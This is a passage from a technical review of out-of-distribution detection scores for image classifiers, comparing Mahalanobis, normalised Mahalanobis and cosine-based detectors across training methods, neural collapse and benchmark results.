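The rule was most useful for identifying when to leave the norm unchanged. For the base-size augreg ViT, FPR95 was 35.7% with raw features, 38.7% at unit length and 35.8% with the selected $\beta$. For the large one, the figures were 25.3%, 28.2% and 25.3%. Full normalisation raised FPR95 by about three percentage points for these networks, almost exactly as in Müller and Hein's tests.

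The two papers agree less well on absolute values, even for the same published networks. For the large EVA-02, Müller and Hein report an average FPR95 of 19.7% with raw features and 17.7% with unit-length features, about half of what Janiak and colleagues found. The softmax baseline also differs, at 27.0% against 43.8%, so the covariance can't be the only cause. Different image preprocessing is another possible cause. Until someone explains the gap, it is safer to compare scores within each paper than between them.

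## How training makes features suit one score or the other

A network's training loss constrains some properties of its features but not others, so it affects whether their norm and covariance contain information a detector can use. Several researchers have trained networks for a particular score, but most changed the network and the score at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

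### What cross-entropy leaves free

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose a ten-class network without biases gives the correct class a logit 5 higher than each of the others. The loss is then log(1 + 9e⁻⁵) = 0.059. Doubling the length of the feature vector doubles the difference to 10 and cuts the loss to 0.0004, so lengthening the vector further can reduce the loss by at most another 0.0004. Training therefore favours long feature vectors without fixing their length, and two images of the same class can have quite different norms but nearly the same loss.

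The loss also does not directly constrain most directions in feature space. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, and ten classes have nine independent differences. In a network with 512 features, a feature vector can therefore move in at least 503 directions without changing the loss. The earlier layers still influence how widely features spread in those directions, but the loss does not directly depend on that spread. This fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that 503 narrow directions were nearly useless for classification but detected images of house numbers well, although they selected those directions by variance.

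### Contrastive training

Contrastive training pulls the features of related images together and pushes those of unrelated images apart. Let $u_i$ be the feature vector of image $i$ after scaling to length one. If image $j$ is related to image $i$, a common form of the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{u_i^\top u_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{u_i^\top u_k/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant and the sum covers the other images in the same training batch. The related image can be an altered copy of the same image, which requires no labels, or another image of the same class. Every product in the formula is a cosine, so rescaling a feature vector doesn't change the loss. This may be why the raw Mahalanobis score did so badly on a contrastive ResNet-50 until Müller and Hein normalised the features.

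Sehwag and colleagues built the SSD detector, which applies Mahalanobis distance to contrastive features and uses no labels. SSD+ is the version that uses labels. *OODformer* (Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, 2021) lists results for SSD+ beside those of earlier methods. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, SSD+ had an AUROC of 99.9% on house numbers and 93.4% on CIFAR-100. With a network trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, a near-OOD pair, it had 78.3%. This was well above the 55.3% for the 2018 Mahalanobis system but almost the same as the 78.0% for softmax confidence, the simplest baseline.

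Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, combined contrastive training with a cosine. Their basic score compares the input with every training feature $z_i$ and multiplies the largest cosine by the input's norm:

$$\|z\|\,\max_i \cos(z_i, z)$$

The norm can be useful even when the loss contains only cosines, because training can still affect it. If cropping an image shifts its feature vector by a distance of 1, at right angles to the vector, a vector of length 5 turns by 11.3° and one of length 10 by only 5.7°. Longer vectors therefore keep the altered copies of a training image closer together in angle, so training can lower the loss by lengthening them, whereas lengthening the vectors of unfamiliar images would not lower it.

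Koner and colleagues report an average AUROC of 94.3% for CSI and 90.0% for SSD with one CIFAR-10 class at a time as ID data, the same setup as in the tests of Yousef and colleagues. The difference doesn't show that cosine similarity is better than Mahalanobis distance, because CSI also trains the network to treat rotated copies of an image as different images.

CIDER, the method from *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, controls how features are arranged on the sphere more directly. One part of its loss pulls each unit-length feature vector towards a direction that represents its class, and another part pushes the class directions apart. Although this gives each class a single centre, CIDER scores inputs with kNN instead of comparing them with the centres.

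The clearest evidence that contrastive training itself helps comes from Sun and colleagues, who compared training with and without it and found that it cut the kNN score's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by almost two thirds.

### A cosine output layer

A classifier can also learn angles directly if its output layer uses cosines as logits. The class probabilities then take the form used in the SSC score, with a scale $s$ in place of the constant $t$. The scale has to be well above 1, because with $s=1$ and ten or more classes, no probability can reach 50%.

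*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) has the network compute the scale $s$ for each image from its features. The detection score is the largest cosine between the feature vector and any class's weight vector, without $s$, so the detector has no constants to tune. The cosine layer lowered classification accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-100.

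The supplementary material to *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Cosine Similarity* (2020), a later version of the paper, compares this detector with the full 2018 Mahalanobis system, whose layer weights and input perturbation need tuning. It gives results for several ways of tuning. The table shows AUROC averaged over seven OOD sets, which include house numbers, food and scenes. The second column of results averages over many choices of the other OOD set.

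| Network and ID data | Mahalanobis, tuned on the test's OOD set | Mahalanobis, tuned on another OOD set | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images | Cosine layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 87.2% | 94.1% | 98.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 90.4% | 70.6% | 90.3% | 96.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 97.9% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 95.7% | 86.2% | 93.7% | 95.3% |

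Tuning the Mahalanobis system on adversarial images requires no OOD data, so it gives the fairest comparison. With that tuning, the cosine layer was ahead by 1.6 to 5.9 points. When the Mahalanobis system could use the test's own OOD data, it did slightly better than the cosine layer on one of the four networks.

The large drops in the second column come from tuning the additions to the Mahalanobis score, not from the distance itself. Techapanurak and colleagues didn't test the plain last-layer score, which has nothing to tune, or Mahalanobis distance on the network with the cosine layer.

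Their ablation suggests that cosines contributed less than the name of the method implies. It used a Wide ResNet, with shrunken ImageNet pictures as OOD data:

| Output layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax baseline | 89.2% | 76.6% |
| Ordinary logits with a predicted scale | 95.7% | 88.7% |
| Cosines with a predicted scale | 95.2% | 91.3% |
| The same, without weight decay on the last layer | 97.7% | 95.8% |

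Replacing logits with cosines lowered the AUROC by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 2.6 on CIFAR-100. The predicted scale $s$ had a much larger effect, perhaps because the network can lower its confidence in a difficult familiar image by reducing $s$, without turning the feature vector away from its class.

A fixed scale would have needed careful tuning. With $s=32$, the AUROC was 96.5% on CIFAR-10 and 89.0% on CIFAR-100. With $s=128$, it fell to 62.0% on CIFAR-10 and rose to 94.8% on CIFAR-100.

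### Cosine training with Mahalanobis distance

Noh, Jeong and Lee (2023), in *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, trained a network with cosine logits but then used Mahalanobis distance for detection. They fixed $s$ at 10 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for CIFAR-100, the values that gave the best classification. Their score is

$$\frac{\|z\|}{\prod_B m_B}$$

where $m_B$ is the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to a class mean after block $B$ of the network. For the last block, they scaled features to length one first, because the raw distances of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped heavily. Müller and Hein applied the same step to ordinary networks two years later.

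Noh and colleagues' argument for the scaling is half right. Gaussian classes with a tied covariance would give log-probabilities that are linear in $z$, apart from a term shared by all classes. Cosines are not linear in $z$, so if the network's probabilities are accurate, its raw features can't follow that model. They then infer that unit-length features may be Gaussian, since the logits are linear in them. Lee and colleagues made the same inference in 2018. It is mistaken because the von Mises-Fisher model described earlier, which is a distribution on the sphere and not a Gaussian, gives exactly the same probabilities when its concentration is $\kappa=s$.

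Their argument for the norm is weaker. They write the cosine and the class probability as fractions, with $\|z\|$ in the cosine's denominator, and conclude that the two denominators are proportional. But multiplying an image's feature vector by any positive number changes its norm but not the class probabilities, so the probabilities can't determine the norm.

The experiments support using the norm. When Noh and colleagues blended CIFAR-10 images with images of house numbers, the norm fell steadily as the house number's share of the blend increased. The effect of length on angles, described above for CSI, could explain this.

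With a DenseNet, Noh and colleagues achieved an average AUROC over six OOD sets of 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.1% and 93.4% for the 2018 Mahalanobis system. Most of that lead came from two sets of cropped images. Techapanurak and colleagues had found that the widely used files for these sets have a black border two pixels wide, which lowered the Mahalanobis system's AUROC in seven of their eight comparisons. Noh and colleagues probably used the same files. On the other four sets, their lead was only 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100, although the Mahalanobis system had the advantage of tuning on OOD data.

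The method doesn't require training a network from scratch. Noh and colleagues took an ordinary DenseNet and retrained its last block and output layer with cosine logits for 20 epochs. The average AUROC was 99.7% on CIFAR-10 and 97.8% on CIFAR-100, while classification accuracy fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points, respectively.

They also compared their method with CSI on a 30-class subset of ImageNet. The earlier blocks could not distinguish the training images from rotated copies that served as artificial OOD data (AUROCs of about 50%), so the comparison used only the last block. CSI averaged 93.6% over eight OOD sets and their simpler method averaged 92.5%. Much of the difference came from pictures of food, where CSI scored 87.0% and the simpler method 80.4%.

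### Separating the network from the score

Koner and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer (ViT) with ordinary cross-entropy, then used several distances to measure how far each input's features lay from the class means. On CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance was slightly better than cosine similarity, and Euclidean distance was the worst, but all the results were within about two points of one another.

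Changing the network made a much larger difference. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the distance-based AUROC was 73.7% for a ResNet and 96.1% for the ViT. Even softmax confidence reached 88.9% on the ViT. Koner and colleagues credit the transformer's ability to relate distant parts of an image, but they had also pretrained the ViT on ImageNet-21K, whose classes include many of the objects treated as OOD.

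Pretraining doesn't fully explain how well a model detects OOD inputs. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet had an AUROC of 90.1%, while a small transformer pretrained on the standard ImageNet had 96.6%.

(As written, the *OODformer* method fits a separate covariance to each class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and this ViT has 768 features, so those matrices have no inverse. The comparison of distances used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class.)

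*MahaVar* also compares distances, averaging results over three ImageNet networks. Euclidean distance, apparently on unit-length features, had an AUROC of 87.4% and an FPR95 of 49.3%, while Mahalanobis++ had 87.8% and 47.4%. The small difference is not reliable evidence that covariance hardly matters, because *MahaVar* adds 0.001 to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix. The variances of unit-length features add up to less than one, so with 2,048 features they average less than 0.0005. The added amount is therefore more than twice the average variance. It corresponds to $\alpha$ above 0.67 in the earlier shrinkage formula, which moves the paper's version of Mahalanobis++ much of the way to Euclidean distance.

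*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) isolates the effect of training by testing 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. The training methods include contrastive learning, many kinds of data augmentation, improved recipes and training on adversarial images. None of the networks was optimised for OOD detection. One comparison averages each network's results over all 21 detectors, which shows how training affects detection in general but not whether it favours cosine similarity or Mahalanobis distance.

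### What neural collapse implies

Ordinary training can also produce features that suit cosine similarity, through neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this effect in 2020. They found that the class means, measured from the overall mean $\mu_0$, approach equal lengths and equal angles between each pair, and that classification becomes equivalent to choosing the nearest class mean.

Let $R$ be the common length of the centred class means, $a$ the length of $z-\mu_0$, and $\theta_c$ the angle between $z-\mu_0$ and the centred mean of class $c$. If the remaining spread within classes has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

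$$d_c^2(z)=\frac{a^2+R^2-2aR\cos\theta_c}{\sigma^2}$$

The nearest class is always the one with the largest centred cosine. The covariance contributes only the constant $\sigma^2$, which doesn't affect the ranking. The Mahalanobis score and the centred cosine score rank inputs with the same $a$ identically, so any difference in their rankings comes from length. Scaling $z-\mu_0$ to length one removes that difference.

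Neural collapse alone isn't enough for this result, because it only makes the spread small and the derivation needs it to be even. Suppose the features of a class have standard deviations of 0.01 in one direction and 0.001 in another. A deviation of 0.005 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 25 in the second. Both numbers would stay the same if the class and the deviations shrank by a factor of a thousand. As long as the spread is uneven, Mahalanobis distance includes information that cosine similarity doesn't, even if the class is very tight.

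The covariance is most useful for detecting OOD inputs that lie close to a class but deviate in one of its narrow directions. If OOD inputs lie far from every class compared with the remaining spread, both scores will detect them.

In Müller and Hein's tests on NINCO, cosine similarity did about as well as Mahalanobis++ on the contrastive ResNet-50, as the derivation predicts for an even spread, but far worse on the augreg ViTs. Training may have made the spread more uneven in some networks than in others, but the tests didn't measure this directly.

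### Using the distances to all classes

Because neural collapse spaces the class means evenly, it may also help to use an input's distances to all of them, not only the nearest. With ten classes whose centred means have length one, an input exactly at one mean has a squared Euclidean distance of 0 from that mean and 2.22 from each of the other nine, so the variance of the ten squared distances is 0.44. A unit-length input at right angles to every class mean has a squared distance of 2 from all of them, so the variance is zero.

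*MahaVar* adds this variance to the Mahalanobis++ score:

$$-\min_c d_c^2(z)+\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\!\left[d_c^2(z)\right]$$

Under neural collapse, with centred features of length one, the variance for Euclidean distances is exactly

$$\frac{4R^2\rho}{C-1}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\rho$ is the share of the feature vector's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the class means. The variance therefore measures how much of the input the known classes can account for. On average, $\rho$ was higher for ID data in all 22 combinations of network and dataset that had at least as many features as classes.

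On ImageNet, adding the variance lowered average FPR95 over the three networks from 47.4% to 44.7%, and on CIFAR-100 from 70.3% to 68.0%. On CIFAR-10, the average fell from 49.6% to 45.6%, but FPR95 on house numbers rose from 60.2% to 83.9%. $\alpha$ was chosen using separate OOD validation data. The variance was a poor score by itself, with an AUROC of 59.9% on ImageNet, because it doesn't measure how far away the nearest class is.

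The theory explains these gains only in part. The paper proves that familiar inputs have higher variance than an OOD input if the OOD input's cosines with all the class means are small enough. Few real inputs could meet that condition. For 1,000 classes, the limit is at most 0.032, while even a random direction in 1,024 dimensions typically has a largest cosine of about 0.10.

The paper also suggests that the method needs at least about as many features as classes, since 1,000 evenly spaced means require 999 dimensions. The AUROC gains of 1.2 points for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 0.3 for a ViT with 768 are consistent with this, but a Swin transformer with 1,024 features also gained 1.2 points. The Swin class means would span 999 of the 1,024 dimensions, so $\rho$ would be about 0.98 even for a random vector and could hardly distinguish in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs.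 Some other property of the distances probably produced the Swin gain.

### Whether tighter classes help

One result supports the idea that neural collapse helps any detector based on class means. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares two layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, with output weights fixed in the evenly spaced arrangement. The paper's measure of spread within classes, where lower means more collapsed, was 3.79 in the earlier layer and 0.09 in the later one. Average detection error over eight OOD sets fell from 90.6% in the earlier layer to 69.5% in the later one, and error was lower in the later layer on seven of the eight sets.

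The more collapsed layer was worse for learning new classification tasks, with an average error of 84.4% compared with 57.4% for the other layer, apparently because collapse had removed detail that the original classes didn't need. The two layers differ in more than their degree of collapse, so the experiment doesn't show that collapse alone improved detection.

Techapanurak and colleagues, however, observed in two-dimensional plots of the features that their cosine network had looser classes than the ordinary network, yet its OOD images overlapped less with the familiar ones. Detection depends on OOD images lying away from the classes, which tight classes don't guarantee.

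In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) argues that tightening the classes can make OOD detection worse. Ray added centre loss, a penalty on the squared distance between each feature vector and its class centre, when training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Classification accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.4%, but average AUROC for detecting house numbers, selected CIFAR-100 classes and random noise fell from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray suggests that the penalty distorts the covariance or leaves less room between classes for OOD inputs to stand out. Centre loss penalises deviations equally in all directions, but the remaining spread can still be uneven.

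The evidence for harm is weak because Ray trained the version without centre loss only once. Five runs with centre loss had AUROCs between 92.1% and 94.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points, so a difference of 1.2 points could be due to chance.

The detector also uses more than the Mahalanobis distance. It combines features from two depths of the network, then feeds the Mahalanobis distance, the largest cosine with a class mean and the uncertainty of the softmax probabilities into a small network trained on noise and house numbers. Using only the deeper features lowered AUROC from 93.7% to 92.7%, again in a single run with centre loss. The reported figures don't show a benefit from training on house numbers, although Ray writes that it helped. AUROC was 93.8% on average and 92.2% on house numbers without this training, and 93.7% and 91.6% with it.

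The plain Mahalanobis baseline averaged 67.9%, 27 points below Ray. It used raw last-layer features from a network that was 87.1% accurate, while Ray's network was 93.1% accurate, so the gap reflects better training as well as normalisation, the extra layer and the learned combination.

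## How the ranking changes with the size of the shift

Most of the comparisons so far average over the OOD data the researchers chose, which can hide that a score does well on one kind of shift and badly on another. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted OOD datasets by their distance from the training data and compared 22 detection scores at each distance. On convolutional networks trained on small images, cosine similarity improved relative to logit-based scores as the shift grew, while Mahalanobis distance rarely ranked first for any size of shift. The network affected the ranking at least as much as the shift did. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis++ ranked first more often than any other score.

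### Networks and scores

The main benchmark covers 280 VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and 40 fine-tuned vision transformers. Their training datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SuperCIFAR-100 (CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broader ones) and TinyImageNet (shrunken ImageNet photographs in 200 classes). The VGG-13 networks were trained with one of three methods: ordinary cross-entropy, a method that also teaches the network to estimate its confidence, or one that also teaches it to abstain.

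Half of the benchmark's scores use the logits or probabilities, and the other half, including Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++ and cosine, use the features. The benchmark doesn't include kNN or the relative Mahalanobis score. In the rest of this section, "cosine" means the benchmark's version, which uses the classifier's weight vectors instead of class means. The VGG-13 results probably hold for centred class means too, but the transformer results may not.

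For each score, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier picked the training settings, such as whether to use dropout, that worked best on in-distribution validation data. Two scores in the same ranking may therefore come from differently trained networks. This makes the comparison fairer, but the ranking then reflects the training settings as well as the formulas.

### Near, mid and far

The grouping uses four distances between datasets, all computed from CLIP features. One is the Fréchet distance between Gaussians fitted to the two datasets:

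$$\mathrm{FD}^2=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

It grows when the means differ or when the covariances do. Another distance also compares whole datasets, through the similarities between pairs of images. The remaining two measure how far a typical OOD image lies from the nearest class, using either the average image of the class or CLIP's encoding of its name. A clustering algorithm then produced these groups:

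| Training data | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SuperCIFAR-100 | The other CIFAR dataset, TinyImageNet | iSUN and LSUN (scenes), house numbers | Places, Textures |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, iSUN, LSUN | Places, Textures | House numbers |

House numbers are usually a far-OOD test for CIFAR networks, but this benchmark puts them in the mid group, so its "far" category differs from OpenOOD's. Although they have the largest Fréchet distance from CIFAR-10, they are about as close to the nearest class as the scene photographs in the mid group.

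Dividing the shifts into three groups instead of OpenOOD's two makes more differences between scores visible. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-100, one score led on mid shifts and two others led on far shifts, whereas with OpenOOD's two groups, eight scores tied on far-OOD data.

Three versions of CLIP ordered the datasets similarly on three of the four distances. But distance in CLIP's features isn't the same as difficulty for the classifier. A classifier that relies on texture or background could be confident about images that CLIP places far away if those images share these cues with a class it was trained on.

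### What AUGRC measures

The benchmark's main metric is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, from *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). A silent failure is an input that the detector accepts but the network gets wrong, and every accepted OOD input counts as a silent failure. AUGRC is the share of all inputs that are silent failures, averaged as the detector goes from accepting nothing to accepting everything, so lower is better.

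If $a$ is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly, then

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

The second term remains even for a perfect detector, because any detector accepts the failures once its threshold is loose enough to accept every input. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier leave misclassified ID images out of their OOD tests, so $a$ is the share of test images that are ID. With equal numbers of ID and OOD images, a perfect detector has an AUGRC of 0.125, one with an AUROC of 90% has 0.150, and guessing gives 0.250.

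For a given network and OOD dataset, $a$ is fixed, so AUGRC and AUROC rank scores identically. The results below are AUGRC values in thousandths. A difference of 0.001 corresponds to 0.4 points of AUROC when ID and OOD images are equally common, and more when they aren't.

The rankings also use an older metric, AURC, which averages the share of failures among only the accepted inputs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes it as the average error rate when the share of inputs to accept is chosen at random. Suppose the highest-scoring of 100 inputs is OOD. If the detector accepts only that input, the risk is 100% under AURC and 1% under AUGRC. A few failures with very high scores can therefore dominate AURC, a flaw that AUGRC corrects.

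Here are some results for one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with iSUN as OOD data:

| Score | AUGRC, in thousandths |
|---|---|
| Cosine | 175.9 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 179.2 |
| Largest softmax probability | 180.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 185.6 |
| GradNorm (based on gradients) | 226.1 |

Cosine similarity was the best of the 22 scores in this test and beat Mahalanobis distance by at least 3.9 points of AUROC.

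### Finding the leading group

Small differences between scores can be due to chance, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report groups of tied winners. They rank the scores on each network and OOD dataset, average the ranks, and use a Friedman test to check whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. A second test compares every pair of scores, and no two scores in a tied group differ significantly.

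In their worked example on detecting misclassified images, the average ranks are 1.7 for an entropy score, 2.2 for learned confidence and 3.1 for softmax confidence. Learned confidence is statistically tied with both others, but softmax confidence is significantly worse than entropy, so only entropy and learned confidence form the leading group.

Comparing 22 scores in pairs takes 231 tests, and the main results are not corrected for multiple testing. A standard correction enlarges the average leading group from 2.8 scores to 5.0 and never removes a member. A score's place in a leading group is therefore fairly secure, but its absence from one is weak evidence that it is worse.

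### Results on small images

The scores that led most often were:

| Shift | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | No clear pattern; Mahalanobis++ among several |
| Mid | Cosine, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA |
| Far | Cosine, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

The Energy score is based on the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits. NNGuide multiplies this score by the input's similarity to nearby training features. fDBD averages the input's distances to the decision boundaries and divides by the input's distance from the overall mean.

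On VGG-13, the cosine score is in 6 of the 12 leading groups for near shifts before correcting for multiple tests and 10 after, so the evidence that logit scores beat it on near shifts is weak. The change on far shifts is clearer, since energy and the largest logit appear in only 3 of the 12 leading groups even with the correction. Cosine seems to rank higher on far shifts mainly because the logit scores drop in the ranking.

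The training data also matters. On TinyImageNet, cosine was the best score overall, while on CIFAR-10 energy alone led on mid shifts.

Across all the networks, including the transformers, feature-based scores made up 49% of the leading groups on near shifts and 81% on far shifts. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier repeated the ranking with FPR95, the share was 52% on near shifts, 42% on mid shifts and 61% on far shifts. The trend towards feature-based scores is therefore much weaker at the threshold most papers use.

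On small images, Mahalanobis++, the normalised version of Mahalanobis distance, beat the raw score in 93% of the VGG-13 comparisons and 61% of the transformer comparisons. However, it was in only 2 of the 48 leading groups, or 8 with the correction.

Low-variance directions seem to be part of the raw Mahalanobis score's problem on VGG-13. Keeping only the directions with the most variance lowered its AUGRC by 24 units, equivalent to at least 9.6 points of AUROC, but didn't bring it into a leading group. On the transformer, the same step raised AUGRC by 3.6 units, which could be due to chance. The cosine score hardly changed on either network, as expected, because it doesn't divide by small variances.

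### Why transformers favour other scores

Several of the transformer's leading scores measure how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. The residual score is the length of that part, and ViM also uses this length. Like Mahalanobis distance, these scores use the low-variance directions, but they don't scale each deviation by the training variance in its direction.

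Kernel PCA looks for main directions too, after a transformation based on the similarity between two images:

$$k(z,z')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1-\cos(z,z')}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The score that performed best on medium-sized shifts uses cosine similarity, but it compares an input with training images instead of with one direction per class. The training images can represent classes with more complicated shapes than a single direction can.

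Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that the transformer's features still contain much information from pretraining that the new classes don't need. Unfamiliar images may stand out in the feature directions that hold this information. The explanation is plausible but untested. As in Koner and colleagues' tests, the pretraining data also included some of the objects treated as OOD, here those in TinyImageNet.

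The result was different again when the same researchers kept DINOv2 or CLIP frozen and trained only an output layer on its features. Mahalanobis++ was the best single choice for far shifts, on average only 0.85 units behind the best score for each network and OOD dataset. ViM was the best choice for near shifts. On these frozen networks, a larger shift favoured Mahalanobis++, whereas on VGG-13 it favoured cosine and fDBD.

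### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 21 of the scores on 47 public networks and eight OOD sets. Clustering by CLIP distance gave only two groups, with NINCO and SSB-hard as near-OOD and the other six sets as far-OOD. They estimated the means and covariance from 100 training images per class, or 100,000 in total. For 2,048 features, the earlier formula therefore predicts a loss of only about 1% from estimation error.

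The gap in this table is the difference in AUGRC between a score and the best score for the same network and OOD set, averaged over all 376 combinations:

| Score | How often it was best | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 34% | 7.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 6% | 16.0 |
| Cosine | – | 7.8 |
| NNGuide | – | 4.6 |

Mahalanobis++ won most often, but NNGuide had a smaller average gap, so Mahalanobis++ must sometimes do much worse than the best method. The results by type of network suggest that this happens mainly on older convolutional networks. Mahalanobis++ was the best single choice for the ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt networks, with average gaps of 1.1, 2.2 and 0.9. Its gap on the other 27 networks must average about 11.5 to give the overall average of 7.2. Sixteen of those 27 are ResNet-50s, and most of the rest are also older convolutional designs.

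The cosine score's average gap was 14.9 on near-OOD data and 5.5 on far-OOD data, so it again did better on larger shifts. These gaps might be smaller with class means instead of weight vectors, since class means worked better for Nguyen and colleagues. The ImageNet networks' weight vectors are only loosely aligned with their centred class means, with typical cosines of about 0.56 to 0.75.

The best single choice also changed with the size of the shift. The entropy of the softmax probabilities was best on near-OOD data, with a gap of 2.8, and fDBD was best on far-OOD data, with a gap of 3.3. The pattern was similar on VGG-13. For the ViTs, however, Mahalanobis++ was best on both kinds of data.

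### Does collapse explain the ranking?

The benchmark also measures how close each network is to neural collapse, where classes form tight, evenly spaced clusters. One of its eight measurements is the misalignment between the matrix of weight vectors, $W$, and the matrix of centred class means, $M$:

$$2-\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(WM)}{\|W\|\,\|M\|}$$

This is zero when the two match perfectly apart from scale. Another measurement compares the spread within classes with the spread between them. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier divide the usual version of it by the number of classes, which changes the comparison between datasets considerably. The table shows both versions for VGG-13:

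| Training data | Spread, as published | Spread, usual version | Misalignment | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0081 | 0.08 | 0.03 | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide |
| SuperCIFAR-100 | 0.0095 | 0.19 | 0.05 | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0079 | 0.79 | 0.13 | fDBD |
| TinyImageNet | 0.0021 | 0.42 | 0.03 | Cosine |

Tight classes don't explain why cosine led on TinyImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. The paper attributes cosine's lead to TinyImageNet having the most tightly collapsed classes, but by the usual measure those classes are about five times looser than CIFAR-10's, with the same alignment. The paper's explanation for CIFAR-100 is better supported. The CIFAR-100 networks are the least collapsed by both the usual spread and the misalignment, and a score based on decision boundaries doesn't need the weight vectors to match the class means.

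A broader test is whether networks with similar collapse measurements also have similar score rankings. The correlation was 0.37 to 0.63 for the three VGG-13 training methods and 0.70 for the transformers. Much of it comes from differences between the four training datasets. After controlling for the dataset, it fell to 0.41 for the transformers and to 0.31 and 0.37 for two of the VGG-13 methods, and it disappeared for the third.

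### Choosing a detector without OOD data

If collapse predicts the ranking, someone could measure it on the training data and choose a detector before seeing any OOD input. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier fitted a logistic regression for each score, using the eight measurements to predict whether the score would be in the leading group. They shortlisted the scores with a predicted probability of at least 50%. They fitted the regressions on the VGG-13 networks and applied them unchanged to 56 ResNet-18s, then to other kinds of network.

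The fitted weights favour cosine when classes are tight and weight vectors align with the class means, which agrees with the theory. For fDBD, the weight on alignment has the opposite sign.

The next table gives average gaps to the best score. A shortlist's gap is the gap of its best member. The last column shows the best single score, which was chosen with hindsight on the transformers and ImageNet networks, and from eight strong candidates on ResNet-18.

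| Networks | Shift | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist | Best single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 (cosine) |
| ResNet-18 | Mid | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 (cosine) |
| ResNet-18 | Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 (cosine) |
| Fine-tuned transformers | All | 3.01 | 2.08 | 7.51 (kernel PCA) |
| ImageNet networks | All | 1.05 | 1.25 | 4.64 (NNGuide) |

On ResNet-18, the predicted shortlists reduced the gap by 55% to 80% compared with always using cosine. This comparison favors the shortlists, because each contains about eight scores and is judged by its best one. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, they reduced the gap by 36% on near and mid shifts and by 65% on far shifts. The collapse measurements therefore help on ResNet-18, though a user would still have to choose one of the roughly eight scores.

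Random shortlists did better than predicted ones on the transformers. Reconstruction scores rarely do best on VGG-13 networks, so models fitted to those networks seldom select the scores that work well on transformers. Fitting the models to other transformers didn't fix this.

On ImageNet, the predicted shortlists contained the best score in 57% of cases, compared with 37% expected by chance. The average gap to the best score was still not significantly smaller than with random shortlists, because several scores are usually close to the best and a random set of eight tends to include one of them.

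The last column may be more useful than the shortlists for someone with a small convolutional network and no OOD data. Cosine was the best single choice at all three distances, and its average gap never exceeded 3.6 units.

### Why other studies name different winners

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of network. Mahalanobis++ came out ahead in Müller and Hein's ImageNet results, as it does on the modern architectures in this benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues favoured cosine after testing convolutional networks, and cosine also does well on convolutional networks in this benchmark. However, Nguyen and colleagues probably compared it with a Mahalanobis score on raw features.

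The ranking also depends on how a test treats misclassified images. Softmax and logit scores often flag ID images that the network misclassifies, because its confidence on them tends to be low. Most OOD tests count these flags as errors, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier leave misclassified ID images out. That probably helps explain why softmax entropy did so well on their near-OOD ImageNet data, while softmax confidence was far behind Mahalanobis++ in Müller and Hein's tests.

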